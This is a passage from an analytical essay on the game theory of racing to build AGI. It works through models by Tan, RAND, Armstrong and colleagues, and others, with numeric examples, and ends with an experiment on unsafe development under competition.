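With a prize of 100 and a 50 percent chance of winning, a contestant will give up as much as a quarter of the chance of survival that its rivals leave. If the rivals add no risk, it accepts up to 25 percentage points of its own. If they already create a 50 percent risk, it accepts only 12.5 points more, but the total risk it tolerates rises to 62.5 percent. A contestant with a poor chance of winning is easier to deter. With the same prize and a background risk of 10 percent, cutting its chance of winning from 50 to 10 percent lowers the total risk it tolerates from 32.5 to about 16 percent.

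The jump to 98 percent depends on the loss staying at 100 while the prize grows. If the loss is also 10,000, the limit is about 40 percent. As with effort, a company that counts only its market value is in the first case, and a founder who fears for their own life is closer to the second.

Danger can limit effort without keeping contestants out. In the simple contest, danger to the prize alone capped effort, however large the prize. It never deters entry, because a contestant with only the prize to lose has L and D both at zero. The right side of the condition is then zero, so entering is worthwhile at any risk short of certainty. Even when the loss from a catastrophe was ten times a very large prize, each contestant had a small expected gain, because contestants who feared it more made less effort and so kept the risk low. Fear of disaster keeps a contestant out mainly when entering carries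 a fixed risk that less effort can't reduce. Switching on an AGI of doubtful safety may carry a risk of that kind.

### Why the size of the disaster can drop out

If entering adds nothing to the risk, q1 equals q0 and the right side of the condition is zero, however large D is. The contestant then enters whenever winning is better than losing. David Tan calls this the cancellation effect and builds a theory of the AGI race on it in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

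In Tan's model, two players each decide when to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first pays a cost I and becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower. With probability π the AGI is safe. The leader then receives the value V, apart from a share S that goes to the follower. With probability 1 − π it is unsafe, and both players lose D. The leader can expect

(1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I,

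and the follower

S × π × V − (1 − π) × D.

The argument rests on three premises. The first is that the loss falls equally on everyone, including the follower. The second is that the follower gets almost nothing even if all goes well, so S is close to zero. The third, which Tan states less directly, is that if a player doesn't deploy, its rival will deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of safety. The expected loss, (1 − π) × D, is then the same whether or not the player deploys, so it cancels out of the comparison. A player therefore deploys as soon as V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S) × π), which doesn't depend on D.

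Suppose V is 60, deployment costs 10, the follower gets nothing and the AGI has an even chance of being safe.

| Loss in a catastrophe | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Advantage of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 100 | −30 | −50 | 20 |
| 1,000 | −480 | −500 | 20 |

With a loss of 100, a player that deploys expects to end up 30 worse off than if nobody had deployed, but 20 better off than if its rival had. Tan calls this situation the "suicide region". It starts at the value where deploying becomes better than following, which is 20 here, and ends at the value where deploying becomes better than a world without AGI, which is 120 when the loss is 100 and 1,020 when the loss is 1,000. Between these values, each player deploys even though both would prefer that nobody did.

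A larger loss widens the region, which Tan presents as a paradox. But the lower edge stays at 20, so the larger loss doesn't lead anyone to deploy who would otherwise have waited. It only makes players regret some deployments they would otherwise have been glad of.

The probability of disaster does not cancel in the same way. If the chance of a safe AGI fell from 50 to 10 percent, the lower edge would rise from 20 to 100, because the leader would collect the prize less often. This discount on the prize deters even a contestant that adds no risk, but only weakly when the prize is worth hundreds of times the cost of deploying.

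The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the first two are stricter than it needs. For the first, Tan assumes that both players lose the same amount and lists this as a limitation. But a player's own loss cancels as long as it is the same whether that player leads or follows, even if the other player would lose ten times as much. The second could be weaker because any S below one half leaves the leader with more than the follower.

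In a version for general readers, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, mutually assured destruction stops being a deterrent and becomes "merely a baseline condition". That phrase describes a background risk exactly, and it assumes that no player's decision changes the baseline.

### Does staying out change the risk?

Tan's model gives one reason to think that it does. He assumes that safety improves with research time, so that the chance of a safe AGI after time τ is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. A rival that deployed later would therefore deploy a safer system, but Tan compares the leader's and follower's payoffs at a single moment.

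Suppose λ is 0.1 per month and seven months have passed. The chance of a safe AGI is about 50.3 percent, and a month later it is 55.1 percent. With V at 60 and a cost of 10, a player who deploys now expects to gain about 20. If the player instead lets the rival deploy a month later, the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, which is worth more than 20 if the loss from catastrophe is above about 430. A player facing a loss of 1,000 would therefore wait, although in Tan's formula the size of the loss makes no difference. If the rival were only a day behind, waiting would be better only if the loss were above about 12,000. So the loss cancels only when the two players are level, and it matters more the further behind the rival is.

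Tan reaches a similar conclusion when he discusses monitoring. If a player can confirm that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, the pressure to go first disappears and the player can wait until deployment is worthwhile in itself. He warns that the same transparency becomes dangerous when deployment is near, because a player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. His model can't show how long anyone would wait, because he derives his results from the payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the best time to deploy for later research.

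A rival may also respond to the contestant's choice. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that enters adds the danger of its own programme and some of the danger of its rival's. This lowers q0, since the rival would be less reckless if left alone. In the example with a prize of 100, suppose that entering brings the total risk to 30 percent. If the rival would run a 10 percent risk by itself, entering is worth 12 and staying out is worth 8, so the contestant does better to enter. If the rival would run only a 5 percent risk by itself, staying out is worth 14, so the contestant does better to stay out.

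It also matters whose technology creates the danger. Tan's third premise holds for a firm that stays behind the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, but it fails for every lab in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. They find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also deploy too late, because each would like to learn from its rivals' experiments without running its own. A follower can learn this way only if it survives the leader's failure, so the result applies to accidents that a society can recover from, but hardly to the extinction-level disasters that Tan has in mind.

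Tan also offers some evidence for the cancellation effect. He points out that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as researchers were warning more loudly about existential risk. The timing fits his theory, but the race could have sped up in the same way if the people in charge thought the warnings were exaggerated or the danger was far away.

### When restraint can last

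Tan was partly responding to *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the same race. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives the smaller amount B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI, and if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Whenever at least one accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the danger of catastrophe.

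Accelerating against a rival that holds back raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and costs it c. If the gain is larger than the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. If the cost is larger, a country does best to hold back when its rival does, so mutual restraint is stable.

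If A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter, the gain from accelerating alone is 20. The table shows what a country can expect with these values.

| Cost of acceleration (c) | Both hold back | Accelerates alone | Holds back alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

If a catastrophe means a loss of 10, a country whose rival holds back would rather race and get 70 than hold back and get 60, so restraint collapses, but with a loss of 30 it would rather keep its 60. A worse catastrophe can therefore restrain a race, which seems to contradict Tan.

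The two models are more consistent than they appear. If the rival accelerates, a country does better by accelerating too, and the advantage is 20 in both rows. The danger cancels out of the comparison because one accelerating country is enough to create all of it. Tan says that the RAND model describes the time before a race begins, when both sides can still hold back, and that his own describes a race already under way. In terms of the entry condition, accelerating adds all of c when the rival is restrained, because there is no background risk, and adds nothing when the rival is already accelerating. Each model is correct for its own case, and the disagreement is over which case real countries are in.

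Abraham and colleagues point out that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. Suppose each country loses 30 if one accelerates and 55 if both do. Against an accelerating rival, holding back is then worth 10 and accelerating only 5. Holding back is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither country accelerates.

They also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, with smaller returns from ordinary AI along the way. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. Suppose the numbers above hold, the cost is 10, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round. Countries that commit to a fixed pace hold back if doing so earns at least 1.1 more per round in ordinary returns than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, holding back has to earn at least 10 more. It may not earn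 more at all, since faster development usually brings better products. But countries that can see each other's conduct can also threaten to accelerate for good if the other does, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That threat can sustain restraint when AGI is far enough off and mutual restraint earns more in the meantime than mutual acceleration.

A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches the same conclusion with a simpler model. It responds to a post by Hunter Ash, who argued that a country can build a nuclear bomb without using it, but that building a superintelligence is the same as using it. He thought a country that held back could not retaliate, so deterrence would require a probability of doom "well north of 50%".

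In the essay's model, doing nothing is worth zero, winning is worth W and losing is worth −W. If the winner loses control of its AI, with probability q, both sides lose D. Against a rival that doesn't build, building is worth (1 − q) × W − q × D, so restraint is stable when q is above W / (W + D). Ash's 50 percent is correct only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. Several heads of AI companies have put the danger at 10 percent or more, or refused to call it negligible, so the author concludes that an agreement with China should be feasible by their own estimates.

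The conclusion applies only when the rival can be trusted to hold back. Against a rival that builds, building is better by (1 − q) × W, and D cancels again. The author accepts this and regards verification as the hard part. One reader also disputed the ratio of D to W, replying that a leader who expects superintelligence to prevent death from ageing might value winning about as much as they fear doom, which would bring the figure back towards 50 percent.

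The essay also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause doom, because the first superintelligence defeats any later one. This assumption works against restraint. In a reply to a reader, the author noted that if a loser's AI could also escape control, refusing to build might be the only equilibrium across the upper range of risk. As a rough estimate of where that range starts, if both systems escape independently with probability q, building against a rival that builds is worthwhile only if q is below W / D. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, restraint is impossible below 10 percent, depends on trust between 10 and about 11 percent, and needs no trust above that. The second system's added risk therefore nearly eliminates the range in which trust decides the outcome.

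Defenders of a moratorium on superintelligence draw on similar results. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarizes the two-country model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, argues that a moratorium is in a country's own interest under specific conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions hold today.

### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

Two countries that watch each other might hold back together, but this is harder for many companies because each one's withdrawal changes so little. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. With more firms, each gives a larger share of its resources to speed, and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value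 for all of them.

Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that firms race because the others are racing. She said a catastrophe would strike a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

An example with invented risks shows how this can happen. The prize is worth 100, a catastrophe costs each firm 100, and losing without a catastrophe is worth nothing.

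| Firms in the race | Risk if all race | Value of racing | Risk if one firm leaves | Value to the firm that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 12% | −12 |
| 10 | 40% | −34 | 38% | −38 |

With two firms, each can expect to gain 20, so both prefer the race to no race. With ten, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning and faces twice the risk, so each would be better off by 34 if nobody built AGI. But a firm that leaves the race lowers the risk by only two percentage points, which is worth 0.02 × 100 = 2 to it, and gives up a chance of winning worth 0.6 × 0.1 × 100 = 6. By the entry condition, leaving makes it 4 worse off.

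The size of the loss still matters here. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the added risk would lower a firm's expected payoff by 20, and the firm would do better to leave. As the number of firms grows, each firm's chance of winning and the risk it adds both shrink. If the added risk shrinks faster, crowding weakens the deterrent. If both shrink at the same rate, a large loss can still drive firms out until so few remain that racing is worthwhile again.

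In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, more resources can reduce the risk, because a well-supplied firm has enough for safety as well as speed. A government that limited computing power in a market of two or three firms could therefore raise the risk, while the same limit in a crowded market would lower it.

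Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from committing to go slowly if its rivals believe the commitment, because they then slow down too. This result comes from a model, but it is further evidence against the premise that one contestant's restraint changes nothing. It also explains why a firm might ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since common rules would release it from a contest that it would lose if it quit alone.

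### Believing that one's own system is safer

So far, entering has added to the risk or left it unchanged, but a contestant may believe that entering lowers the risk because a rival would win with a more dangerous system. Then q1 is below q0, and the right side of the entry condition is negative. The contestant enters even if the prize is worth no more to it than losing safely, and a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to enter.

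Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. If a player thinks that its own AGI would be safe with probability πs and its rival's with probability πr, the advantage of deploying first gains a new term, D × (πs − πr). With nothing for the follower, the player deploys as soon as V exceeds

(I − D × (πs − πr)) / πs.

The table applies this formula to a deployment cost of 10. Each entry is the smallest prize for which a player will deploy. The player gives its own system a 50 percent chance of being safe in the first two cases and 45 percent in the last, against 50 percent for the rival's.

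| Loss in a catastrophe | Thinks both systems equally safe | Thinks its own safer by 5 points | Thinks its own less safe by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 33 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 20 | Deploys at any value | 133 |

Once the loss reaches 200, a player that believes its system is five points safer than its rival's will deploy an AGI that is worth nothing to it. Tan concludes that the players most worried about existential risk have the strongest incentive to race if they trust their rivals less than themselves. Fear of disaster holds back only a player that thinks its own system is the more dangerous one. This is self-deterrence in the full sense, and competition is unlikely to select for the modesty it requires.

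He connects the result to the unilateralist's curse, described by Nick Bostrom and colleagues. When several well-meaning people could each take a risky step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits takes it, so the step happens more often than it should. Two rivals can't both have the safer system, so if both act as though they did, at least one is racing because of a mistake, even though it believes it is acting responsibly.

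The belief may be correct, though. Tan notes that if players invest different amounts in safety research, one system really will be safer. Even then, a safer contestant can increase the danger by entering, because its entry may hurry everyone. Suppose a rival would run a 30 percent risk alone, a new entrant's system would be 10 points safer, and each has an even chance of winning. If the competition changes nothing else, entry lowers the risk to 25 percent, the average of 20 and 30. If the competition makes both systems 8 points more dangerous, the average is 33 percent, and entry has raised the risk. A safer entrant reduces the danger only if its safety advantage multiplied by its chance of winning is larger than the danger that the extra competition adds to each system. A contestant that compares only the two systems, as Tan's formula does, leaves out this added danger and will enter too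 readily.

Tan doubts that a serious but survivable accident, a "warning shot", would make developers cooperate, as some people expect. If the accident only convinces players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, the larger loss cancels out or, for a player that thinks itself safer than its rival, becomes a reason to hurry. This seems too pessimistic, because an accident would probably also change estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, and a player that thinks safety less likely needs a larger prize before it will deploy. The effect would also depend on whose accident it was. A failure in a rival's laboratory would widen the safety advantage that a developer believes it has, giving it more reason to race, while a failure in its own could turn that advantage into a disadvantage and give it a reason to hold back.

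## When losing looks as bad as disaster

Self-deterrence requires that losers keep something a catastrophe would destroy. In the entry example, a contestant that lost without a catastrophe still received 20. Some contestants expect defeat to leave them with much less. A government may believe that a hostile power with superintelligence would subjugate it, and the founders of a struggling company may expect bankruptcy. A catastrophe would be little worse for them than defeat.

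Suppose, as before, that the prize is 100, a catastrophe is worth −100, the background risk is 10 percent, and a contestant that enters has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Now let L, the value of losing safely, fall to −50. Staying out is worth 0.9 × (−50) − 0.1 × 100 = −55. Entering is worth 25 − 125 × q1, where q1 is the total risk of catastrophe, so the contestant enters at any total risk below 64 percent.

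| Value of losing safely (L) | What a catastrophe takes from a safe loser (L + D) | Highest total risk at which the contestant enters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 32.5% |
| 0 | 100 | 40% |
| −50 | 50 | 64% |
| −100 | 0 | Any risk |

In the last row, staying out is worth −100 whether or not a catastrophe happens, while entering offers some chance of the prize. If losing were worth −150, the contestant would prefer a certain catastrophe to its rival's victory.

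The prospect of a terrible defeat removes a contestant's caution only if a catastrophe would be no worse. If losing is worth −100 and a catastrophe is worth −1,000, the contestant stays out once the total risk of catastrophe is above 19 percent.

### Enmity in a race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) built this idea into an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

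A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e is the enmity between the teams, not the mathematical constant. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the entry example, enmity is (V − L) / (V + D), so the four rows of the table have enmities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

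Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth s − (1 − e) × s = e × s, so the gain is ε × e × s / µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This costs it ε/n. The two are equal when

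s = µ / (e × n),

and teams take every precaution if this comes to 1 or more. With two teams and µ = 1, there is no risk of disaster up to an enmity of 0.5. The risk is 33 percent at an enmity of 0.75 and 50 percent at 1.

The penalty ε/n is self-deterrence because it comes from a team's fear that it will win and then destroy the prize. It doesn't depend on enmity, so teams keep some precautions even when they hate each other as much as they fear disaster. Such teams would enter the race at any risk, but once in it they still prefer winning safely to winning and causing a disaster. Their precautions disappear only as µ approaches zero, when skill hardly matters and the least careful team wins.

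The second team matters more when every team knows the others' capabilities. Let Δ be the leader's capability advantage over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must accept a safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Conceding is worth (1 − e) × s. The second team concedes as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e.

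With an advantage of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The second team could win only with a safety below 0.2, and conceding is worth 0.2 to it, so its fear of disaster keeps it from trying. At an enmity of 1, conceding is worth nothing, and the second team would drop every precaution to win. The leader's safety then falls to 0.2, the size of its advantage.

The table gives the probability of disaster under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. Here µ = 1, so the largest possible difference in skill just makes up for the time lost to full precautions.

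| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams are ignorant, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble. The numbers depend heavily on µ, which Armstrong and colleagues don't estimate. If µ were 2, two ignorant teams with an enmity of 1 would take full precautions.

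The two-country model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues only in the scale of its payoffs, although the paper presents it as a departure because a catastrophe can cost more than winning is worth. In the two-country model, winning is worth 1, losing 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. Adding C to all three and dividing by 1 + C gives the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues, with an enmity of W / (1 + C). If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (C = 9), the enmity is 0.1.

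### States that have fallen behind

The newer model adds a choice for each country between racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, and pausing, which carries none. A country that pauses can still win, so pausing here means developing slowly and carefully. The table gives the smallest C at which each side pauses, calculated from the paper's formulas with W = 1 and the lower of the paper's two levels of technological uncertainty.

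| Leader's chance of winning at equal pace | Leader pauses if the laggard does | Leader pauses even if the laggard races | Laggard pauses if the leader does | Laggard pauses even if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 95% | Always | Always | 3.9 | 17.8 |

A country far ahead pauses no matter how mild a catastrophe would be, because racing would endanger a victory it can almost count on. The country behind has little to protect, so it races against a paused leader unless a catastrophe is about four times as bad as winning is good. Countries pause more readily when defeat is milder. With W at 0.7, two evenly matched countries need a C of only 0.8 instead of 1.6 to sustain a mutual pause, and 5.9 instead of 8.9 for one to pause alone.

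In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can wait and catch up. Each state learns more about the technology over time, and in each period it either waits or deploys a version of it. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, where e is the level of enmity. Stafford and colleagues keep e below 1 because the leaders of two rival states might each prefer the other's dominance to the annihilation of both countries.

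A simplified version, in which the leader is sure to win if the laggard waits, makes the laggard's choice easy to follow. Waiting is worth −e. If the laggard deploys, it wins with probability p, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses as before. Deploying is better when

e × (p + d) > d.

Suppose d is 11 percent. A laggard close behind the leader, with p at 39 percent, gambles at any enmity above 0.22, while one far behind, with p at only 4 percent, gambles only if its enmity is above 0.73. The full model has the same pattern, and when a very hostile laggard close behind gambles, the leader may take greater risks as well. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also tended to choose the unsafe option more when they were behind.

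The danger can therefore fall when a hostile laggard catches up. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, a laggard that deploys the best version it can build runs an 11 percent risk of disaster, while a state that has caught up can deploy an equally powerful version at a 1 percent risk because it understands that version better. Other countries might then make the world safer by helping the laggard, or by helping the leader so much that the laggard gives up, although Stafford and colleagues think reducing the hostility may work better than either.

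Making a technology safer can also lead states to use it more. In another example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version a state can build carries a risk above about 20 percent, neither state deploys it until someone has fully mastered the technology. Below about 17 percent, both deploy it at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely. Once states are using their most powerful versions at every stage, further improvements in safety only reduce the danger. Very hostile states reach that point while the technology is still quite dangerous, so safety research is less likely to increase the danger among them than among moderate rivals.

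### Companies with little left to lose

A company near failure is like a laggard that expects ruin. Its owners usually have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Suppose a company has an even chance of winning a prize of 100, and keeps its existing business if it loses without a catastrophe. Its rival's system is safe, so only the company could cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would destroy its business and cause harm to others that would cost the owners 500 if they were liable. The table gives the highest risk at which the owners would want to go ahead.

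| Value of the existing business | Owners pay for the harm | Owners have limited liability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 50% |
| 5 | 9% | 91% |
| 0 | 9% | Any risk |

If the owners must pay for the harm, a failing company is about as careful as a healthy one. With limited liability, the owners can lose only the value of the business, which is almost nothing if the company is failing. Liability laws can deter unsafe deployment, as Tan argued, only if the developer has enough money to pay and the courts survive the catastrophe. Investors could also replace founders whose fear for their own lives makes them more cautious.

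Limited liability can also lead a risk-averse contestant to spend more. Skaperdas and Gan (1995) found in *Risk Aversion in Contests* that, under limited liability, the more risk-averse of two contestants always has the better chance of winning. Without limited liability, the more risk-averse contestant may or may not have the better chance, and when contestants divide the prize according to their efforts, risk aversion makes no difference.

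In *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments*, Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues (2017) studied a related case that helps explain the result, in which only the winner pays its expenses. An example is a golfer whose sponsor covers the costs in return for a share of any winnings, and a founder who spends investors' money is in a similar position. Spending more can't make losing worse, so a risk-averse contestant spends more to reduce its chance of losing.

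Suppose two contestants, each with savings of 100, compete for a prize of 100 under Tullock's simple rule. If both pay their costs up front, each spends 25 if risk-neutral and about 24 if risk-averse, where risk aversion means valuing money by its square root. If only the winner pays, each spends 33 if risk-neutral and 36 if risk-averse, and the risk-averse figure rises to 50 if they have no savings. Neither of these papers includes a catastrophe, but they give reason to doubt that cautious people will run a cautious company, since risk-averse contestants with no savings spend the most when only the winner pays.

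One remedy is to make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues to firms that pledge part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. The losers value those donations too, so they have less to fear from a rival's victory. Suppose the enmity between the firms is 1, they pledge half of the prize, and they consider the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The enmity that guides their decisions then falls to 0.625, and a firm with an advantage of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. If the firms considered the donations as bad as a disaster, the pledge would change nothing.

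Bova and colleagues find that firms have most to gain from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous. The pledge is useful only if the losers believe the winner will keep it, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner with that much wealth might be able to obstruct the courts.

### How much would the loser lose?

Supporters of racing often describe defeat as so bad that the risk of catastrophe would do little to deter them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay on AI reportedly influenced American policymakers, wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The fear is that an authoritarian state would use AGI to dominate the world permanently, abolish free elections and entrench total control over its population.

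In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this premise is overstated. Very advanced AI might dominate a country that has only today's systems, but it might not dominate one whose AI is slightly behind. They suggest that dominance might require a gap as large as a capability level of 30 for the leader and 15 for the rival. Such a gap would be hard to open, partly because military strength depends in part on manufacturing large numbers of weapons, which takes time. Rivals can also steal the leader's models. AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a cybersecurity scale from 1 to 5, and reaching even level 4 would take far more than a few months. A rival that still expected to lose might sabotage the leader's data centres.

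They also argue that racing makes a catastrophe more likely. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Even if developers solved alignment, the problem of making an AI act as its makers intend, other dangers would remain, such as a preventive war by a country that expects to lose the race.

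They present their conclusion as a table of payoffs. Each country receives 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. A country that races alone also receives 3, reduced from 4 because it may not achieve dominance, and the country that holds back alone receives 0. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint. But the 0 should rise too, since a winner that cannot dominate does less harm to the loser. If it rose above 1, a country would do better to hold back even against a rival that races. With the 0 unchanged, racing is still the better response to a rival that races, although they decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race.

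The usual reply is that AI could soon improve itself, turning a lead of a few months into an enormous one before anybody could steal or copy the technology. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, some analysts worry that the leader could then locate its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a perfect missile defence. The rival could no longer threaten nuclear retaliation, so nothing would stop the leader from keeping it behind for good. The political scientist James Fearon answers that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even against superintelligence. But stronger cybersecurity, perhaps with AI's help, might stop the thefts, so today's evidence can't settle the matter.

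Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that AI that improves itself very quickly is also the kind most likely to escape control, in which case no country would dominate. This supports restraint for a country that considers permanent defeat better than catastrophe, but a country that thinks them equally bad has no reason to care about the extra risk.

Even a permanent defeat may be less bad than a catastrophe, and Compton took this view of a Nazi victory. *Racing to the Precipice* allows defeat to be as bad as a disaster but not worse, so it leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how features built into AI chips could support agreements between states, concedes that its model is probably unrealistic in treating defeat and disaster as equally bad. States would probably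 rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AIs.

The same study adds that a milder defeat could make a state more tempted to break an agreement, because a state that races may lose. Suppose an agreement under which nobody wins is worth 0, and a state that breaks it starts a race with an even chance of winning. The prize is worth 100 and a catastrophe −100. If losing without a catastrophe is worth 0, racing is better than keeping the agreement at any risk of catastrophe below 33 percent. If losing is worth −50, the threshold falls to 20 percent, and if it is worth −100, racing is never better. Fear of defeat therefore makes a state reckless when it expects its rival to race regardless, but more willing to keep an agreement when it trusts its rival to do the same.

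## What experiments and the conduct of AI developers show

The models assume that contestants judge the added risk correctly and weigh it against their better odds of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports the most direct test with people, an online experiment that ran between June 2024 and July 2025.

### A race with a private risk

The researchers paired participants, and each person played a company in a technological race. In every round, both chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone further by the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied participants split the prize.

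Participants also earned more from unsafe development in every round, whatever their rival chose. Against a safe rival, a participant earned 2.4 units by choosing unsafe development and 1 by choosing safe development. Against an unsafe rival, the payoffs were 2 and 0.6.

At the end of the race, only the winner (or both participants, if they tied) risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's own choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants could see their current risk on the screen throughout.

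The table gives average earnings for people who never vary their choice, calculated from the researchers' formulas.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Always safe against an unsafe rival | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, unsafe development earns more than safe development whatever the rival does. When it is 60 or 90 percent, each person does best by matching the rival, so it can be stable for both to develop safely or for both to develop unsafely, as in Polborn's model.

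Participants could also vary their choices from round to round, which makes constant safety hard to sustain. A lead of half a step wins the whole prize, so this contest is as decisive as an all-pay auction. A player who takes one unsafe step and then only safe ones therefore beats a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that one step adds only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raises average earnings from about 59 to 99.

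The researchers therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's last choice, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. With a maximum risk of 10 or 60 percent, the only equilibria among the four strategies have both people choosing unsafe development in every round. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and then copy the rival, so both choose safe development in every round.

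*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of unsafe choices that its theory predicts when higher-earning strategies spread through a population. That prediction is compared here with what participants did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

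Participants were more careful than the theory predicts when the danger was low or moderate, and far more reckless when it was high. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a winner who chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time had about an even chance of losing everything. The researchers had planned in advance to compare maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and they found no measurable difference. Participants' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict how they played.

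Even the fall from 64 to 56 percent is uncertain. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. Once they controlled for nationality and other traits, the differences between risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

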